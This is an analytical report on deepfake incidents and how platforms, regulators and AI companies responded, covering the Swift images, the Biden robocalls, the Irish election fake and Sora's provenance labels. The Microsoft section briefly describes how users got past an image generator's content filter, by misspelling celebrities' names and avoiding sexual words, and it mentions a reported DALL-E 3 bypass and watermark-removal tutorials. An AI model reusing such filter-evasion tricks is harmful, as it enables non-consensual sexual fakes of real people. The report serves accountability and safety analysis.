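### Microsoft's fix

The evidence that the pictures came from Designer, Microsoft's free image generator, is good but circumstantial. 404 Media found that the Telegram group used it, and Decker saw message-board users discussing ways around its filters. But the 4chan thread also covered other tools, including DALL-E, an OpenAI model that Designer partly relied on. OpenAI denied that anyone had made the pictures with ChatGPT or through its API. Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* reports that Microsoft could not reproduce the pictures and had found no evidence that users had bypassed its filters for explicit content.

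Failing to reproduce a picture proves little, since a generator makes a different one each time and Microsoft may not have had the user's exact prompt. Comparing the viral pictures with stored outputs, as NIST suggests, would be a better test. Microsoft doesn't mention such a comparison in its published statements.

Microsoft tightened the tool anyway. Users had been getting past the text filter by slightly misspelling celebrities' names and by describing suggestive scenes without sexual words. VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* reports 404 Media's finding that neither trick worked after the update. According to Platformer, Microsoft was blocking certain keywords within hours of the pictures making news, which would put the first part of the fix before X's search block. The keyword blocking still came almost three weeks after the first known picture appeared.

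Microsoft may have had a warning before that. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3*, Shane Jones, an engineering lead at the company, reported a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards on 1 December 2023. An internal security desk closed the case the same day and told him to try OpenAI's website. Jones did so on 9 December and says he got no reply. Microsoft later said that a senior product leader had passed his report to OpenAI, and both companies said his technique did not bypass their filters. Nobody has shown that the 4chan users relied on the same technique, so acting on his report might not have prevented anything. Still, the security desk said it monitored Microsoft's network and accounts for security threats, so it was the wrong place to report harmful images.

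Neil Turkewitz, a former music industry executive, objected that the fix might protect celebrities while leaving less famous people exposed. In March 2024, after CNBC reported other disturbing outputs, Microsoft blocked more prompts. Stuff's *Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts* (2024) confirmed that the tool now refused "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", but found that it could still produce questionable images. Blocking words at the model stops harmless requests that contain them, misses harmful requests worded differently, and covers only one company's tool. In August 2025 Grok Imagine, a generator from Elon Musk's AI company, produced explicit images of Swift from an innocuous prompt, according to *Taylor Swift deepfake pornography controversy*.

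### What X blocked and what it left open

During the block, a search for Swift's name on X returned "Something went wrong. Try reloading." X described the block as a temporary action taken out of caution. The BBC, in *X blocks searches for Taylor Swift after explicit AI images*, could not establish when the block had begun or whether X had ever blocked searches for another name.

X already had a tool for blocking searches. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that in December 2022 it had launched the ability to block all results for chosen terms, and that it had since added more than 2,500 words and phrases linked to child sexual exploitation. X did not say whether it used the same tool to block searches for Swift, but that seems likely.

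Reporters tried many variations of the search. The results below combine CNN's tests with those in Value the Markets' *X pauses Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images spread* and Today in the Markets' *X blocks Taylor Swift searches after fake AI videos go viral*.

| Search on X | Result during the block |
|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | Error |
| taylorswift | Error |
| Taylor Swift AI | Error |
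| Taylor AI | Error |
| "Taylor Swift", in quotation marks | Normal results |
| Taylor AND Swift | Normal results |
| Taylor Swift, under the "Media" tab | Results still shown |

X did not explain why quotation marks made a difference, but its software most likely compared the typed text with a list of forbidden phrases. Text with quotation marks, or with AND in the middle, would no longer have matched the list, but the search engine still treated it as a search for posts about Swift. Blocking searches by their meaning would have caught all of these variants.

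CNN reported the gap on Saturday, and it was still open on Monday. X may have left it open deliberately so that determined fans and journalists could keep searching, though it did not mention this in any of its quoted statements. The "Media" tab is harder to excuse because it collects posts with pictures and videos. On Saturday, the block hid ordinary text posts about Swift but left open the page best suited to finding images.

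After X restored searches for Swift's name, it apparently kept "Taylor Swift AI" blocked. That phrase was the better one to block from the start, because people who typed it were far more likely to be looking for the fakes. Instagram kept showing normal results for Swift's name and put a warning on "Taylor Swift AI", according to SFist's *X and Other Platforms Restrict Searches for Taylor Swift* (2024). YouTube's 2019 change, which only disabled searching for recent uploads, also left ordinary searches working.

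### Which viewers a search block can reach

A search block affects people who have heard about the pictures and search for them on X. The Verge reported that "Taylor Swift AI" became a trending topic in some regions, and Thalen found links to the pictures under it. Tapping a trending topic on X opens a search for that phrase, so for a time the company was promoting a results page that it later shut down. It could have removed the phrase from its trends on the first day, without finding any copies of the images and with almost no effect on anyone else.

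The search block did not stop people from seeing the images in their feeds, through direct links or in saved files sent by friends. It also had no effect on Telegram, 4chan, Facebook or web search engines. It came too late to prevent any of the roughly 45 million views of the most famous post, which X had removed two days before reporters noticed the block.

X has not disclosed how many people found the pictures through search. It told senators that it does not disclose whether or how much its software recommended posts it later removed. The 24,000 reposts suggest that much of the audience came through feeds, where a search block has no effect.

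Decker's defence of the measure is still reasonable. Limiting search is the simplest thing a company can do when it doesn't know where all the copies are. It would have made more sense as a stopgap on Wednesday night, while moderators looked for copies, than on Saturday.

### The cost to everyone else

On the Sunday of the block, Swift attended a football game that sent her boyfriend's team to the Super Bowl. People searching for news or photographs of her that weekend got an error message, as did fans trying to find and report the fakes. Blocking searches is also an odd way to protect a victim, because it removes her name from search along with the abuse.

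The message gave no reason for the missing results, which encouraged people to invent one. On 29 January viral posts claimed that Musk, X's owner, was hiding an old photograph of Swift with biscuits decorated in support of Joe Biden. Snopes had to explain that the block was a response to the fake images, which X could easily have said in a short notice.

Some fans welcomed the block despite its drawbacks. A block could be easier to justify for a less famous person, since few strangers have a lawful reason to search for a private individual's name. But many people share a name, and the block would hide posts by others with the same name too.

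### Fans flood the search results

Swift's fans began responding before X blocked searches for her name. They reported the posts in large numbers and shared ordinary pictures of her under the hashtag #ProtectTaylorSwift. They also filled search results for "Taylor Swift AI" with positive messages, according to an analysis by the firm Blackbird.AI in NBC News' *Taylor Swift's name not searchable on X days after sexually explicit deepfakes*.

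When fans post harmless content under a phrase that others are searching for, fakes make up a smaller share of the results. For example, if 10 of the 20 newest posts contain a fake and fans add 60 harmless ones, the share falls from a half to one in eight. This helps most when results appear in date order. If X ranks them by popularity, a fake with hundreds of thousands of likes can stay at the top no matter how many posts fans add.

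Flooding can also backfire, because a burst of posts containing a phrase makes it trend. Fans who wrote "Taylor Swift AI" may have helped keep it on the trending list, where people who had never heard of the pictures could see it. #ProtectTaylorSwift did not contain the search phrase, but it did less to dilute the results.

Blackbird.AI's analysis, as NBC reported it, covers what fans posted and doesn't show whether fewer people saw the fakes. The search block undid part of the fans' work by hiding their messages too. Many fans credited their mass reporting for the suspension of the main account, and they may be right, though the account stayed up for about 17 hours.

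Very few victims could get this kind of help. Hickenlooper's letter mentions a 17-year-old actress who reported fake pornographic images of herself to X and found them still there more than a month later.

### No published measurement of the effect

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the search block affected the spread of the images. Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X* stated that the spread slowed only after X blocked the searches, but gave no data. It also dated the block to Sunday, a day after CNN and NBC had seen it. Even with the right date, a slowdown would be weak evidence that the block worked, because X was deleting posts at the same time and interest would have faded anyway.

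The only relevant figure comes from X and concerns child sexual abuse material. X told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a recent measure, apparently the term-blocking tool, had reduced "successful searches" for known patterns by over 99% since December 2022. If a successful search is one that returns results, the number falls automatically when X stops returning any. The figure doesn't show how many people switched to other words, or whether fewer people saw the material.

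X also reported that child abuse material got more views through search than through any other part of the platform. A search block may well be useful for such material, because people who want it know the code words and search for them. The Swift pictures, however, also reached people who had not searched for anything.

X could have tested the block properly because it measures views and knew when the block started and ended. It could have compared hourly views of known copies of the images before, during and after the block, separating views through search from views in feeds. If views through search fell while views in feeds continued their earlier decline, the block probably worked. A rise in searches for the name in quotation marks would show how many people were getting around it. Outside researchers can't run this test without X's data.

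### Did the companies warn one another?

There is no public record of X, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or Telegram exchanging fingerprints of the images or warning one another during the incident. Meta said it had worked to remove content that appeared "across different internet services", but did not say how it had learned of the content. Microsoft described changes to its own tool.

The companies may still have been in contact. Employees who handle such cases at different companies may know one another, and a phone call or a shared folder of images would leave no public trace. Microsoft says it passed Jones's report to OpenAI, and the public learned of it only because Jones wrote to members of Congress.

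X was not receiving hashes from StopNCII when the images spread. After a Senate hearing on 31 January, the company told senators that it was still evaluating whether to join the service. Its existing hash-sharing arrangements covered child sexual abuse material and, through GIFCT, terrorist content.

It is not known whether X fingerprinted the Swift images for its own use. It was able to, since it already checked every upload against hashes of child abuse material. The list would have been short at first, because the detection company Reality Defender found only a couple of dozen distinct AI-generated images. Facebook's shared list for the Christchurch video covered more than 800 versions. Matching would have caught simple re-uploads of the Swift images, but not the new fakes that soon followed. X said publicly that it was removing "all identified images", which could mean automatic matching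 or moderators deleting posts one at a time.

The senators' written questions about the Swift case didn't establish whether companies shared fingerprints of the images. Alex Padilla asked X to commit to reporting how common such images were, and X replied that it would work "with all stakeholders". Hickenlooper asked how long removals took, but not about sharing fingerprints. In January 2026, a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) still asked platforms whether they used hashing or fingerprinting to stop people from re-uploading known abusive images.

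## Fake voices and news reports before elections in New Hampshire and Ireland

A takedown or a correction can protect an election only until the polls close. In New Hampshire in January 2024, thousands of voters received phone calls imitating President Biden's voice. In Ireland in October 2025, a fake television report announced that the leading presidential candidate had withdrawn. The telephone companies that carried the New Hampshire calls must help trace suspicious calls, but the social networks where the Irish video spread have no such duty.

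### The Biden calls

The fullest account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, which reconstructed the scheme from emails, text messages and subpoenaed records. At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to a street magician he knew. The magician, who earned $150, ran it through ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions 76 minutes later.

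The voice told Democrats to save their vote for November, implying that they couldn't vote then if they voted in Tuesday's primary. Kramer set the caller ID to the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The call undermined a campaign she was helping to run, which asked voters to write Biden's name on the primary ballot.

The calls were due to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, and by 7:12 p.m. a calling firm had placed 9,581 of them, nearly three per second. The first confused recipient phoned Sullivan at about 6:17 p.m., and she dismissed it. After ten more calls she left her dinner to deal with the problem. She complained to the state attorney general's office at 9:11 on Monday morning, 14 hours after the last fake call, when only voicemails were left to take down.

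Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, analysed the recording and attributed it to ElevenLabs' speech engine. The magician later confirmed this to NBC News. Bloomberg reported on 26 January, three days after the primary, that ElevenLabs had suspended the account behind the recording. The suspension was faster than most model-level fixes, but it stopped only one customer, who had already delivered the recording.

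### How the telephone industry traces a call

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the number was fake. He was wrong, because traceback doesn't rely on the number that appears on the screen. It works roughly like this:

1. An investigator starts with one call: the number that received it, the number displayed and the time.
2. The recipient's phone company checks its records to see which company handed it the call.
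3. That company checks its own records, and so on back to the carrier that first put the call on the network.
4. The first carrier names its customer.

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that the FCC selects under a 2019 law, sends these requests, and FCC rules require carriers to answer within 24 hours. Here the requests led to the carrier Lingo Telecom, which named Life Corp. as the company that had sent it the calls. The FCC had both names by 31 January. In subpoena answers dated 7 February, Life named Voice Broadcasting, a firm under the same ownership, and its client, Kramer. The authorities therefore had Kramer's name 17 days after the calls, more than two weeks before the magician told his story in public.

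On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls. It also told all other US carriers that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if it failed to comply within 48 hours. This was a severe threat, because a phone company can't stay in business if no other carrier will connect its calls. On the same day New Hampshire's attorney general and a task force of state attorneys general sent similar demands to Life. Two days later the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls with artificial voices cover AI-cloned voices.

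### The penalties and the verdict

The FCC fined Kramer in September 2024. It had verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious:

3,000 × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000

Lingo's offence concerned caller-ID authentication, in which the first carrier digitally certifies that the caller has the right to use a number. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), Lingo insisted that it had complied with all the rules and helped identify the callers. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, and in August Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

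New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot* reports 26 charges. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of every charge that went to trial.

The FCC fined Kramer for using a false phone number, not for cloning a voice. A caller-ID violation doesn't depend on what the caller says, although the FCC used the message as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive. The FCC therefore avoided most of the argument over whether a political message was protected speech. Kramer never responded to the proposed fine, so nobody presented the opposing case.

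### Why social networks have no traceback

Investigators can trace a phone call back along its route because each company keeps a record of the company before it. Videos leave no such trail when people copy them between platforms. If someone saves a clip from Facebook and posts it on X, X can see which account uploaded the file but not where the user got it, and Facebook may not know that anyone saved it. Even tracing the clip to its first upload would only identify an account, and the user might have made the clip with any of dozens of tools.

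The law also treats carriers and platforms differently. Carriers depend on one another for access to the network, so a regulator can threaten to have a careless one cut off. Neither US nor EU law requires platforms to help a central body trace a post to its first uploader. Such a duty could also unmask a whistleblower or someone mocking the government, which is a good reason to hesitate. A narrower rule would require platforms to preserve upload records in a confirmed election incident and hand them over on a court's order. This would help investigators, but probably not before polling day, just as traceback did not identify Kramer in time for the primary.

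### The fake report about Catherine Connolly

On 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, accounts called RTÉ News AI posted a fake bulletin from RTÉ, the public broadcaster, on Facebook and YouTube. An imitation of a well-known newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and a fake Connolly confirmed it with regret. A fake correspondent said the vote was cancelled and her rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president.

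Another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn on 5 October, although the law kept his name on the ballot, according to ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. A voter who half remembered that news could easily believe that a second candidate had withdrawn. In RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*, a lawyer who advises the government on AI said he checked other news sites before he thought to look at which page had posted the video.

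Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, told a parliamentary committee that his staff spotted the video at 10:30 p.m. and alerted Meta before midnight, according to the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*. They used a priority channel that platforms open to selected bodies. Connolly's campaign also reported the video to the platforms and complained to the commission, and the Irish Independent newspaper contacted Meta.

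The published accounts disagree about when Meta acted and how many people had watched by then:

| Account | When Meta removed the video or page | Views on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| O'Leary, in the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians* | By 4 a.m. on Wednesday | Thousands |
| RTÉ | Tuesday | Thousands |
| The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) | Wednesday, with the video live for almost 12 hours | Almost 30,000 |
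| The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* | No time given | Over 160,000 |

O'Leary also said that his staff caught the video within minutes of its appearing online, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. If so, and if the video was gone by 4 a.m., it was up for less than six hours. If it was instead live for almost 12 hours before being gone by 4 a.m., it must have appeared at around four on Tuesday afternoon, and the commission took more than six hours to find it, which is still respectable but much longer than O'Leary said. Meta could settle the question by disclosing when the video was posted and when it was removed. The view counts may come from different moments, or some may include other videos on the page.

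YouTube was slower. The channel was still up on Wednesday morning, and some of its videos had been there for over a month. YouTube then closed the channel for impersonation. It is unclear whether anyone told YouTube about the video on Tuesday night. O'Leary's account to the committee mentions only Meta, and the commission's statement at the time, in the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*, refers to "platforms" in general.

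People could still watch the video on X after Meta had removed it. ODIHR found that X labelled the election deepfakes as manipulated, whereas Meta and YouTube's parent company removed them. There is no report of X taking the video down before Friday, and nobody has published a count of re-uploads on any service. Copies may well have stayed online after the original was removed, as happened in another case that year. After TikTok removed a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, researchers found four posts with other versions there, according to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025). The Carney video also spread widely on X.

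Connolly led the polls by 18 points before the fake video appeared, and she went on to win. The video may still have done harm, but any effect was too small to change the result.

### Who could order what

Nobody in Ireland could compel Meta to remove the video that night. Parliament passed a law in 2022 to give the Electoral Commission powers over online disinformation, but the government had not brought those powers into force, partly because the European Commission doubted that they were compatible with EU law. Ireland's media regulator contacted the platforms too. Its chairman told the same committee that the regulator's role was to judge whether the platforms had acted appropriately, not to ask for takedowns.

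The Electoral Commission's *Annual Report* (2026) describes a request made through the platforms' reporting channels, not an order. Meta complied, though O'Leary warned that other companies are less willing to do so.

About a month after the election, he also told the committee that he did not know where the video came from and had no power to investigate. In New Hampshire, investigators had a name after 17 days, and the FCC later penalised both Kramer and Lingo, the carrier that had put calls on the network. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025) called legal action over such videos "a challenge" under Irish law. No authority has publicly identified the AI tool behind the video either, so there was no model provider to ask for a fix.

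### What the companies had promised

On 16 February 2024, less than four weeks after the New Hampshire calls, twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and ElevenLabs. The accord covered convincing fakes of candidates and false information about when, where and how to vote. The Connolly video fits that description. The signatories promised to work on detection and provenance data, and to deal appropriately with deceptive election content on their services.

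The companies that signed the accord were more cautious about helping one another. They agreed only to explore ways of sharing tools and technical signals in response to incidents, so a company could comply without sharing anything. The accord included no deadlines, penalties or outside audits.

The accord was written for 2024, so the Irish election is not a strict test of it. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had made similar commitments under an EU code on disinformation, and O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, examined how they handled reports during the campaign. The two researchers work for EDMO Ireland, part of an EU-funded network that monitors disinformation. Their team reported 177 posts and accounts that seemed to break the platforms' own rules:

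| Type of item | Reported | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation | 85 | 13 |
| Illegal content, mostly photographs of ballots | 49 | 49 |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | 13 |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 |
| Incitement to violence | 2 | 2 |
| Political advertising | 2 | 1 |

The platforms acted on 49% of the items overall, but on only 30% when illegal items, which need little judgement, are excluded. YouTube acted on eight of nine AI-generated items, mostly by adding a label, and TikTok acted on five of ten. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn acted on none of their seven. One video that TikTok left up showed an Irish politician in handcuffs, much like the invented picture of the mayor.

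It seems odd that Meta acted on none of the items the researchers reported when it had quickly removed the Connolly video. The researchers' items may have been less serious, but Meta may also find it harder to ignore an electoral commission that calls three days before a vote than a university project.

TikTok took six hours on average to respond to a report, Meta eight and LinkedIn about twenty, and many items stayed up for days. Meta took reports through a portal, TikTok through a tool, and YouTube and LinkedIn each through named employees, so someone who found one video on three services had to report it three times. X took no part because it had left the EU code in 2023. It left GIFCT two years later.

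The Connolly video would have been an easy case for sharing signals. The Facebook page and the YouTube channel had practically the same name, so Meta could have alerted YouTube to the channel with a one-line message, without a fingerprint. There is no public record that it did. There was also an earlier chance in September, when an X account with similar videos apparently disappeared, according to a researcher who spoke to RTÉ.

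Labels were not a reliable safeguard. *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, counted 43 AI-made posts about the election and found labels on only 14% of them. The Connolly video had a label on YouTube but not on Facebook, where far more people watched it.

### A network too large for one report at a time

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), an incident report from a Canadian research centre, describes a network harder to contain than the single Irish video, which a commission employee could recognise and report. The network had at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, they posted 3,201 videos, mostly about Canada and its trade war with the United States, and received 22.1 million plays. In that period, Quebec and British Columbia held elections, Alberta held a referendum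 and Americans voted in the midterms.

The researchers found the accounts by following shared formats, titles, captions and typos from one to the next. They compared some of the videos with real influencers' footage. One reel turned about 21 seconds of an American woman talking about dating into a commentary on Canadian job losses. Her hair and eyes closely matched the original, with pixel-value correlations of 0.90 and 0.84, where 1 means identical. The correlation for her mouth was only 0.61, because AI had redrawn it to fit a new voice. Another account used one clip of a man for six different scripts.

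A fingerprint of the stolen clip might catch several of these fakes, since most of the frame stays the same. But it would also match the influencer's genuine video, so a platform could not simply block every match.

The average video had about 6,900 plays, too few for most of them to count as an incident. Together, though, they reached a large audience, and one invented story about a 48-hour ultimatum from Donald Trump accounted for 5.1 million plays. The number of new videos rose from two a day to 108. At that rate, an election official who reported each one separately would have had to send a report every 13 minutes, day and night.

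TikTok applied its own AI label to 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage, and the network didn't disclose the use of AI in any of its videos. All the accounts were still active on 11 November, the day before publication. The platforms' own detection performed poorly, but this doesn't show how they respond to a direct warning.

Steel concluded that the operators are almost certainly outside North America, mainly because their posting times don't fit its time zones. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China, which is a lead but not proof of who runs them.

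### Can a correction replace removal?

A correction was the only option for the New Hampshire calls. Sullivan spent Sunday evening and all of Monday trying to reach voters, and the White House confirmed on Monday that the call was fake. Many of the people reached by news coverage had never received the call, and some people who had received it surely missed the coverage.

In principle, a second round of calls would have worked better, because the calling firm had a list of the numbers it had dialled and could have reached almost exactly the same people within an hour. But nobody had traced the firm by Tuesday. Platforms, by contrast, usually know which logged-in accounts have watched a video. Meta could have shown the people who had watched the Connolly fake a short notice that she was still a candidate and that the vote would go ahead on Friday. None of the published reports mentions such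 a notice.

The fake about Connolly was unusually easy to correct because the candidate, the commission and the real RTÉ could all say whether the election was taking place. Connolly did so on Wednesday, about two days before polls opened. A rumour about her private life would have been much harder to disprove in that time. O'Leary pointed out that serious fakes tend to appear in the last few days because there is little time to disprove them.

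To prepare for similar cases, Britain's Electoral Commission is building a system to notify candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting, according to *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026). The commission's chief executive cited the Connolly video. A warning lets a candidate reply at once, whatever the platform decides. But if a deepfake appears on polling day, three hours is long enough that some people who believe it will miss their chance to vote before they see a denial.

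Corrections also depend on platforms displaying them. During the Irish campaign, a quotation falsely attributed to a High Court judge spread on Facebook. O'Brien and Culloty reported six versions to Meta, along with a fact-check by The Journal, Meta's fact-checking partner in Ireland. Meta took no action on any of them. TikTok had an election fact-checking page but did not update it during the campaign. YouTube's labels are outside the video file, so they are lost when someone downloads the clip.

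A correction should therefore go out first, because it needs nobody's permission and helps people who saw a copy elsewhere. It isn't enough by itself when a fake tells people not to vote, because each hour the video stays up adds viewers who may never see the correction and could miss their chance to vote.

### Political speech and satire

Moderators in a hurry will delete some jokes and fair criticism. O'Brien and Culloty found that platform representatives often seemed unfamiliar with the Irish campaign. The accord's signatories promised to pay attention to satire and political expression.

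The Journal noted that the page behind the Connolly video described itself as "NOT The Real RTE News!", a disclaimer its owners could use as a defence. Liz Carolan, who writes about democracy and technology, told RTÉ that a quick look at the page would show it was not satire. The disclaimer did not appear in the clip itself, so people who received the video from a friend would not have seen it.

Other AI videos from the same campaign deserve protection. ISD describes one where Connolly and Humphreys ride donkeys while a jockey in "spoil the vote" colours overtakes them. Nobody could mistake it for news, and spoiling a ballot is a lawful protest. A rule against all realistic AI depictions of candidates shortly before a vote might still ban it.

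A narrower rule would cover fakes in which a real person or news organisation appears to make a false statement about whether, when or how to vote, or about who is standing. Platforms would remove the Connolly video under this rule but leave the donkeys up. The video of the handcuffed politician would also fall outside the rule, so a platform could label it or stop recommending it while somebody checked the facts. Meta and YouTube did something similar when they justified their removals by their rules against impersonation, which don't require a view on anyone's politics.

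Some mistakes would remain, and an appeal that succeeds a week after the vote is little use to a satirist. ODIHR cites figures from an independent appeals body for EU users, which upheld the platforms' decisions in just over six out of ten cases where it could review the content. People mostly appeal when they think a decision was wrong, so the error rate for all removals is probably much lower than these cases suggest. The risk of mistakes is still a reason to keep the rule for immediate removal short.

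## Sora videos that lost their labels on other platforms

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. Users could post a video in the app's own feed or download it and post it elsewhere. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that every video would carry a visible watermark and signed metadata. Other platforms should therefore have been able to recognise Sora videos on their own, but the marks often disappeared or the platforms did not read them.

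### Martin Luther King and Bryan Cranston

At launch OpenAI said it would block depictions of public figures who had not opted in, but in practice the block did not cover historical figures. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), a law journal article, mentions fakes of Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and Stephen Hawking, and reports that the app was downloaded a million times in under five days. Videos of King stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police spread across social media, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*.

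Fortune (2025) reported that King's daughter Bernice objected to the "demeaning, disjointed" use of his image. Late on 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop depicting him for the time being. The fix came at most 16 days after the complaint, since the app had opened only 16 days earlier. OpenAI also allowed the estates of other historical figures to opt out, but each family has to discover the problem and ask.

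The actor Bryan Cranston's case was different because OpenAI's rules already required living people to opt in. Sora reproduced his voice and likeness anyway, so the filter had failed. Cranston went to his union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October they reported in a joint statement with OpenAI and several talent agencies that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). That was 20 days after launch, which is again an upper limit for the time from complaint to fix. OpenAI took a similar approach to copyrighted characters, which it agreed to block when rights holders asked, according to The Washington Post (2025).

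Both fixes were slower than Microsoft's response to the Swift pictures, when it added its first keyword blocks within hours. This was perhaps partly because OpenAI was negotiating what its rules should be as well as repairing a filter. Both complainants also had the backing of an organisation that OpenAI had good reason to listen to.

### The end of the app

By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed some of its rules. Users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they declared that they had consent. At launch OpenAI had promised a visible watermark on all outputs, but its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) promised one only on "many outputs". Videos made from photographs of people would still have one whenever users shared them.

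OpenAI published those rules on 23 March and announced the next day that it was closing Sora. It wanted to focus its staff and computing power elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It did not cite the disputes over deepfakes as a reason. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the version for software developers to close on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Later in the year, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the product might return.

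### Why a fix at the model does not recall a file

A fake video of Martin Luther King Jr. swearing appeared directly beneath OpenAI's announcement on X that it was pausing depictions of him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). The pause could not affect videos that users had already downloaded, because these play without contacting OpenAI.

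Inside the Sora app, anyone who had registered their likeness could see and delete any video that used it, including other users' drafts. But once another user had downloaded a video and posted it on TikTok, the person in it had to ask TikTok to remove it.

Closing the app didn't remove Sora videos already on other platforms. Field (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that civil society groups criticized the closure for leaving people without redress for lasting harms. The closure may also make old videos harder to trace. OpenAI had internal image and audio search tools that could link a video to Sora, but it plans to delete all data associated with people's use of the product. If those tools compare a suspect video with stored ones, they will stop working unless OpenAI keeps at least the stored videos' fingerprints.

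### What each mark records

The signed metadata follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The public name for these records is Content Credentials. In outline, they work like this:

1. The generator writes a record of how the file came about, for example that OpenAI's software made it using generative AI.
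2. It adds a cryptographic hash of the file to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. Anyone with a free checking tool can confirm who signed the record and whether the file still matches the hash.

This makes it very hard to alter the record unnoticed, but the record can still be lost. Platforms normally convert uploads into smaller versions that no longer match the hash, and the software often drops the metadata anyway. To preserve the history, a platform has to read the record before converting the file, then attach a newly signed record to the converted version.

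A hidden watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes changes that people don't notice but a detector can find. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID for images in May and for audio in July. It described metadata and watermarks as complementary, because metadata holds more information and watermarks better survive changes such as screenshots.

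| Mark | What it records | Who can read it | After ordinary re-encoding | After cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | The tool's logo and, on later Sora videos, the creator's name | Any viewer | Stays visible | Depends on the crop; Sora's mark moved around the frame |
| C2PA metadata | The tool, the signer and the recorded edits | Anyone with the file and a checking tool | Usually lost or no longer valid | Lost unless the editing software supports the standard |
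| SynthID | That a participating company's tool made or edited the content | Anyone, through the companies' checking tools, for supported types of file | Usually still detectable | Usually still detectable, less reliably in a small fragment |

Some Sora videos lacked some or all of their labels before anyone uploaded them to another platform. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that the developer version of Sora added neither the visible watermark nor the metadata, and that subscribers to the most expensive plan could download some videos without the watermark. The Decoder later found that one common way of saving a video from the website produced a file without credentials. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reported that tutorials on removing the watermark appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of Sora's launch.

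Chatbots were little help to viewers who saw no watermark. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of the Sora fakes, The Decoder reported. Grok attributed one to a nonexistent programme called "Sora News". Google's Gemini also did poorly on Sora videos, but NewsGuard found that it recognised all five test images from Google's own generator, even without the visible watermark. This is consistent with Gemini reading Google's hidden watermark.

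### Tests of labels across platforms

In October 2025, reporters at The Washington Post made a Sora video and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials from OpenAI. They posted it with default settings on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. None of the eight kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube labeled the video, and users had to open its description to see the label, "Altered or synthetic content". Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own four of the eight platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

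One video is enough to show that platforms discard credentials, but not to estimate how often they label AI content. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published two larger audits. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports another, which used files from ten AI tools.

| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 Sora video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 uploads |
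| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 posts, or 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% of items on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 images and videos on up to 4 platforms each | 36 of 59 uploads, or 61% |

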